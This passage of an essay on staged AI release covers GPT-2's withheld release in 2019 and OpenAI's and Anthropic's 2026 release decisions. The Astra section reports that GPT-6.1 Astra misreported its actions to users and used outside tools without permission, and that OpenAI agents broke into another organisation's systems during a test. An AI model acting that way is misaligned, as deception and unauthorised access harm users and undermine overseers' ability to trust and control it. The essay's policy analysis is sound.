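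The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the Anthropic order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model's cyber capabilities are "critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without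 a person guiding each step.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach this level, the first of its models to do so, but judged that new safeguards made release acceptable. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that the model did not refuse.

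OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the rollout to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. However, the first group had exclusive access to Astra for only days, whereas Anthropic waited nine weeks before offering the public a Mythos-class model.

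On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays from the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done and sometimes used outside tools without permission, even where this might be unsafe. Pearl concluded that OpenAI had simply declined to ship a faulty product.

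OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, whereas it had held back GPT-2 because of what people might do with it. Vetting users would have done little about Astra's behaviour, since the model's mistakes could still have harmed trustworthy customers. Keeping a model from the public also leaves risks inside the company. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test.

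### Who should decide

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) supported OpenAI's decision to cancel the model but argued that no private company should make that decision. A company that delays a release loses money and customers, and a less careful competitor may profit. Jackson also pointed to OpenAI's record of failing to contain its models during development, and to its failure to promptly tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson proposed a regulatory framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

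Some people suspected, much as critics had in 2019, that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Jackson thought this was probably not the whole explanation, because investors were already reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

The June order supports the case for giving government a say over model releases, but it also shows the risks. The government overruled a company's decision to release a model, but it used a power meant for exports, gave few reasons and affected users it had not meant to reach. Jackson and Anthropic both want public authorities to have a say. Anthropic objected to the lack of a clear procedure, and a licensing law could supply one if officials had the expertise to judge the evidence.

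The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer might limit an API to vetted users, widen access gradually as it monitors the model in use, or hold back the weights at first.

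The code therefore recognises giving some users access before others and delaying the publication of weights, but it does not require either. Developers choose the safeguards that suit their model and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The Act also allows the European Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because the Act does not require official approval before release, the company still makes the initial decision.

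## Was OpenAI right to hold GPT-2 back?

The delay was defensible, more because it gave the field practice with staged release than because it prevented harm. OpenAI had reason to be careful in February 2019, though it had little evidence for the specific misuses it named. Most of those misuses came years later, with much better models. Two students also published their own version of the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original, so withholding it delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

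### "Too dangerous to release"

People usually remember the episode by this phrase, but OpenAI did not use it in the February announcement. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called its decision an experiment that might be mistaken.

Headlines soon dropped the doubt about whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. On 15 February, the day after the announcement, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) still included "may be". That same day, Cockburn's (2019) Independent article, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, presented the danger as OpenAI's settled view. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* had a similar headline, but the article reported only that the system could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In November, The Verge's headline, *OpenAI has published the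 text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*, again attributed the claim to the company. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration.

According to The Next Web, the story immediately became about the withholding, and few outlets covered just the research. OpenAI was partly responsible for this. It announced flatly in the second paragraph of a long post that it would not release the trained model, and didn't mention its doubts until near the end. It also let a few news outlets try a demonstration version, as Nolan reports.

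The case for caution in February was mainly that nobody knew what the model could do. GPT-2 had set records on seven of eight language tests without being trained for any of them. It had over ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones, so OpenAI expected further gains from even larger models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that researchers had to "prod" such a model to discover its abilities, and that many outsiders were better at thinking of malicious uses than OpenAI was (quoted in BetaNews' *Fake news*).

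This uncertainty justified a pause, but not much confidence in any particular harm. Clark later conceded the point in *Import AI 375* (2024), a five-year retrospective on GPT-2 in Clark's newsletter. Clark wrote that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each misuse it predicted. For example, it had warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone.

The marginal risk of releasing the full model was also higher in February than in November. In February, the main alternatives were human writers and much smaller models. By November, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version or the students' copy of the full model. OpenAI's earlier releases were therefore part of the reason the marginal risk had fallen.

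Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the original caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because nobody in 2019 understood what the model's effects would be. He also credits OpenAI with testing the risk while it could still turn the model off. That description fits a hosted service better than GPT-2, because OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall one it had already published.

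### Whether the harm came

In November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, having looked mainly in public forums. The value of that finding depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice any misuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI initially thought there was a 50% chance that amateurs were misusing GPT-2 and a 50% chance that a government was. Suppose it would have noticed misuse by amateurs 80% of the time and misuse by a government 10% of the time. Finding nothing would then be fairly good evidence against amateur misuse, lowering its probability to about 17%, but almost no evidence against government misuse, which would still have a probability of about 47%.

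GPT-3 provided better evidence, because people used it through OpenAI's own service, where the company could observe them. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes hundreds of actors the company caught trying to misuse the model. Their purposes went well beyond disinformation and included advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

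OpenAI had also expected propagandists to generate long articles of the kind earlier campaigns had written by hand, so it limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study found that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to believe short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. The GPT-2 credibility surveys had used newspaper-style stories, so they may have measured the less important kind of misuse.

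Clark said that by 2024 every malicious use on OpenAI's original list had occurred, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He thought the effects had been less serious than expected. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

Clark traced the error in timing to a habit of asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups have OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse grew when simple products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy interface could do for fake text what a popular app had done for fake video, but they could not predict when.

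Even models much stronger than GPT-2 have not guaranteed propagandists an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none had meaningfully increased its audience through OpenAI's services. That August OpenAI banned accounts behind another operation, run from Iran, and found that most of the operation's social media posts had drawn few or no likes, shares or comments.

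If these stronger models brought so little extra reach, GPT-2 would probably have added little to a similar campaign in 2019. But this comparison is limited because OpenAI can catch only people who use its own services, and a more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### The copies

IFLScience reported that OpenAI had heard of at least five replications of GPT-2 by August 2019. That month, Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their replication, including its weights.

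Gokaslan and Cohen had no previous experience with language models when they and their colleagues replicated GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) explains that they adapted the code for Grover and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages linked from Reddit. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it for free. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that publishing the model would help researchers detect machine-written text. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a related warning that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could also have copied GPT-2.

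Connor Leahy's attempt shows that copying GPT-2 was harder than this success suggests. Earlier that summer, Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result on 1 July, and asked readers to challenge the decision. His model was much weaker than OpenAI's. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. On a set of Wikipedia articles, they scored 18.67 and 43.79.

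Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in the training set-up made the copy of GPT-2 perform poorly. Errors in the evaluation, including test data that overlapped with the training data, had hidden the problem. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had already released.

Leahy withheld it anyway after talking to OpenAI staff and other researchers. One reason was that somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. The larger reason was symbolic, as Leahy wanted researchers to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before anyone built something truly dangerous.

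Defenders of the delay can reply that withholding the weights could still hold back less skilled misusers, even if a government or a good graduate student could rebuild the model. Few spammers could spend $50,000 or fix a faulty training run. But this argument works only until somebody publishes a good copy, and after August a misuser needed only the skill to download and run one. OpenAI had also found that the amateurs discussing misuse understood little about machine learning, so there was probably little amateur misuse to delay. The argument was reasonable in February, but the delay had little benefit in practice.

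Falling costs would soon have ended this protection anyway. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a two-hundredfold fall. If the decline was steady, the cost halved about every eight months. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a lower figure of around $20 for a comparable model. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so quickly. This is a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but OpenAI had only tried to gain time.

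Clark also suspects that the delay encouraged copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The subtitle of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits that explanation. Grover, another of Clark's examples, fits it less well, because its developers wanted to study defences against fake news and adopted a staged release too.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many of the critics in 2019 suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to make GPT-2 look impressive, and an AI publication printed an open letter urging the company to release it. The suspicion was understandable, because journalists had tried a model that most researchers could not test. However, a publicity stunt would have needed only the February announcement. OpenAI then spent months negotiating with research partners and publishing material on detection before it released the full model.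 It may well have wanted attention too, but that would not make the staged release useless.

The complaint that OpenAI was abandoning open science is easier to assess. OpenAI's secrecy made it harder for other scientists to check its work. Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their training data as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had not published its criteria. They also tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation, without success.

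Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. This argument is only partly convincing. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, including the full model. The detector it released in November was a different language model trained on GPT-2's output, so other researchers could have built something similar from the samples. But only OpenAI's partners could fine-tune the full GPT-2 and test whether detection still worked.

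In the same article, Clark defended the decision by arguing that AI researchers would need examples to learn from. If they succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people, they would face far more serious decisions about what to release. They had no earlier decisions of this kind to draw on, so OpenAI was creating examples. On this view, GPT-2's modest abilities were an advantage, because a mistake would do little harm.

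Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, agreed that the staged release was "a useful experiment" and said the debate had uncovered many subtle problems in deciding when and how to publish. The Partnership was working on publication norms with OpenAI at the time, which gave Eckersley some reason to favour the staged release.

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate. But Huyen expected it to set a precedent, since people would now see staged release as an option. Of the judgements made in 2019, this one has held up best. Companies now release models in stages, although they usually add users or abilities at each stage instead of releasing larger versions.

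Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". The distinction is useful because a few months' delay hindered researchers relatively little, while the dramatic announcement damaged OpenAI's credibility and drew attention to the possible misuses.

### How the participants judged it later

Clark and Miles Brundage wrote the February announcement with five others, so both were later judging their own decision. Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with two of those five, Dario and Daniela Amodei.

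Clark's 2024 essay is mostly self-critical. Its main lesson is that people who understand a technology may correctly predict what will go wrong but are poor at predicting when, on what scale and how badly. Clark therefore became wary of using imagined future harms to justify strict rules now, including licences for developing AI, and warned that governments rarely give up powers. Clark still supported the 2019 announcement's proposal that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Clark's company, Anthropic, might have needed a licence, which gave Clark a commercial interest in arguing against licensing. The admission about GPT-2 is more persuasive because it reflects badly on Clark's own work.

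In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different explanation, attributing the decision to hold GPT-2 back to the company's former belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". By 2025, OpenAI expected gradual progress and preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes a version of the passage that called the caution "disproportionate", so OpenAI seems to have softened the wording after publication.

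Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, rejected this account. Brundage wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 depended on a sudden leap, and that releasing the model in steps was an early form of iterative deployment. Brundage also recalled that many security experts thanked OpenAI at the time.

The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI's stated concerns were fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which requires AGI. Clark remembers that the staff saw GPT-2 as a precursor to stronger models they could build by enlarging it, which is a belief in gradual progress. But OpenAI's later account is not entirely wrong, because Clark did describe GPT-2 in 2019 as practice for AGI. Such practice makes sense whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually.

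Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If a company remembers holding GPT-2 back as foolish, it may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays a release, which Brundage called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from released products also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

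This seems to conflict with Clark's lesson that strong claims need strong evidence, but Brundage and Clark were mainly discussing different decisions. Brundage was defending a company's choice to delay its own model for a few months, which it can reverse at any time, while Clark was warning against laws that might last for decades. It is reasonable to ask for much less evidence before delaying a model than before passing such a law.

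### The false-alarm argument

Sceptics now treat GPT-2 as the first in a series of exaggerated warnings from AI companies. They argue that when a company raises the alarm over a harmless model, people are less likely to believe the next warning. They made the same argument in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted" (quoted by The Decoder).

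The two cases differ in their evidence. OpenAI had shown selected text samples and listed things people might do with them. Anthropic could point to software flaws that Mythos had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. People outside the company had also noticed a broader change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been mostly junk until they suddenly improved about a month earlier.

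GPT-2 probably made some people more cynical, but the damage appears limited. About 50 organisations joined Anthropic's programme at the start, and within months the US government was treating a model of the same class as a matter of national security. OpenAI could have reduced the damage further by testing its claims before announcing them. Its partners at Cornell had survey results on the credibility of GPT-2's articles by August 2019. A similar survey before the February announcement would have given critics a measurement to argue about instead of samples OpenAI had hand-picked.
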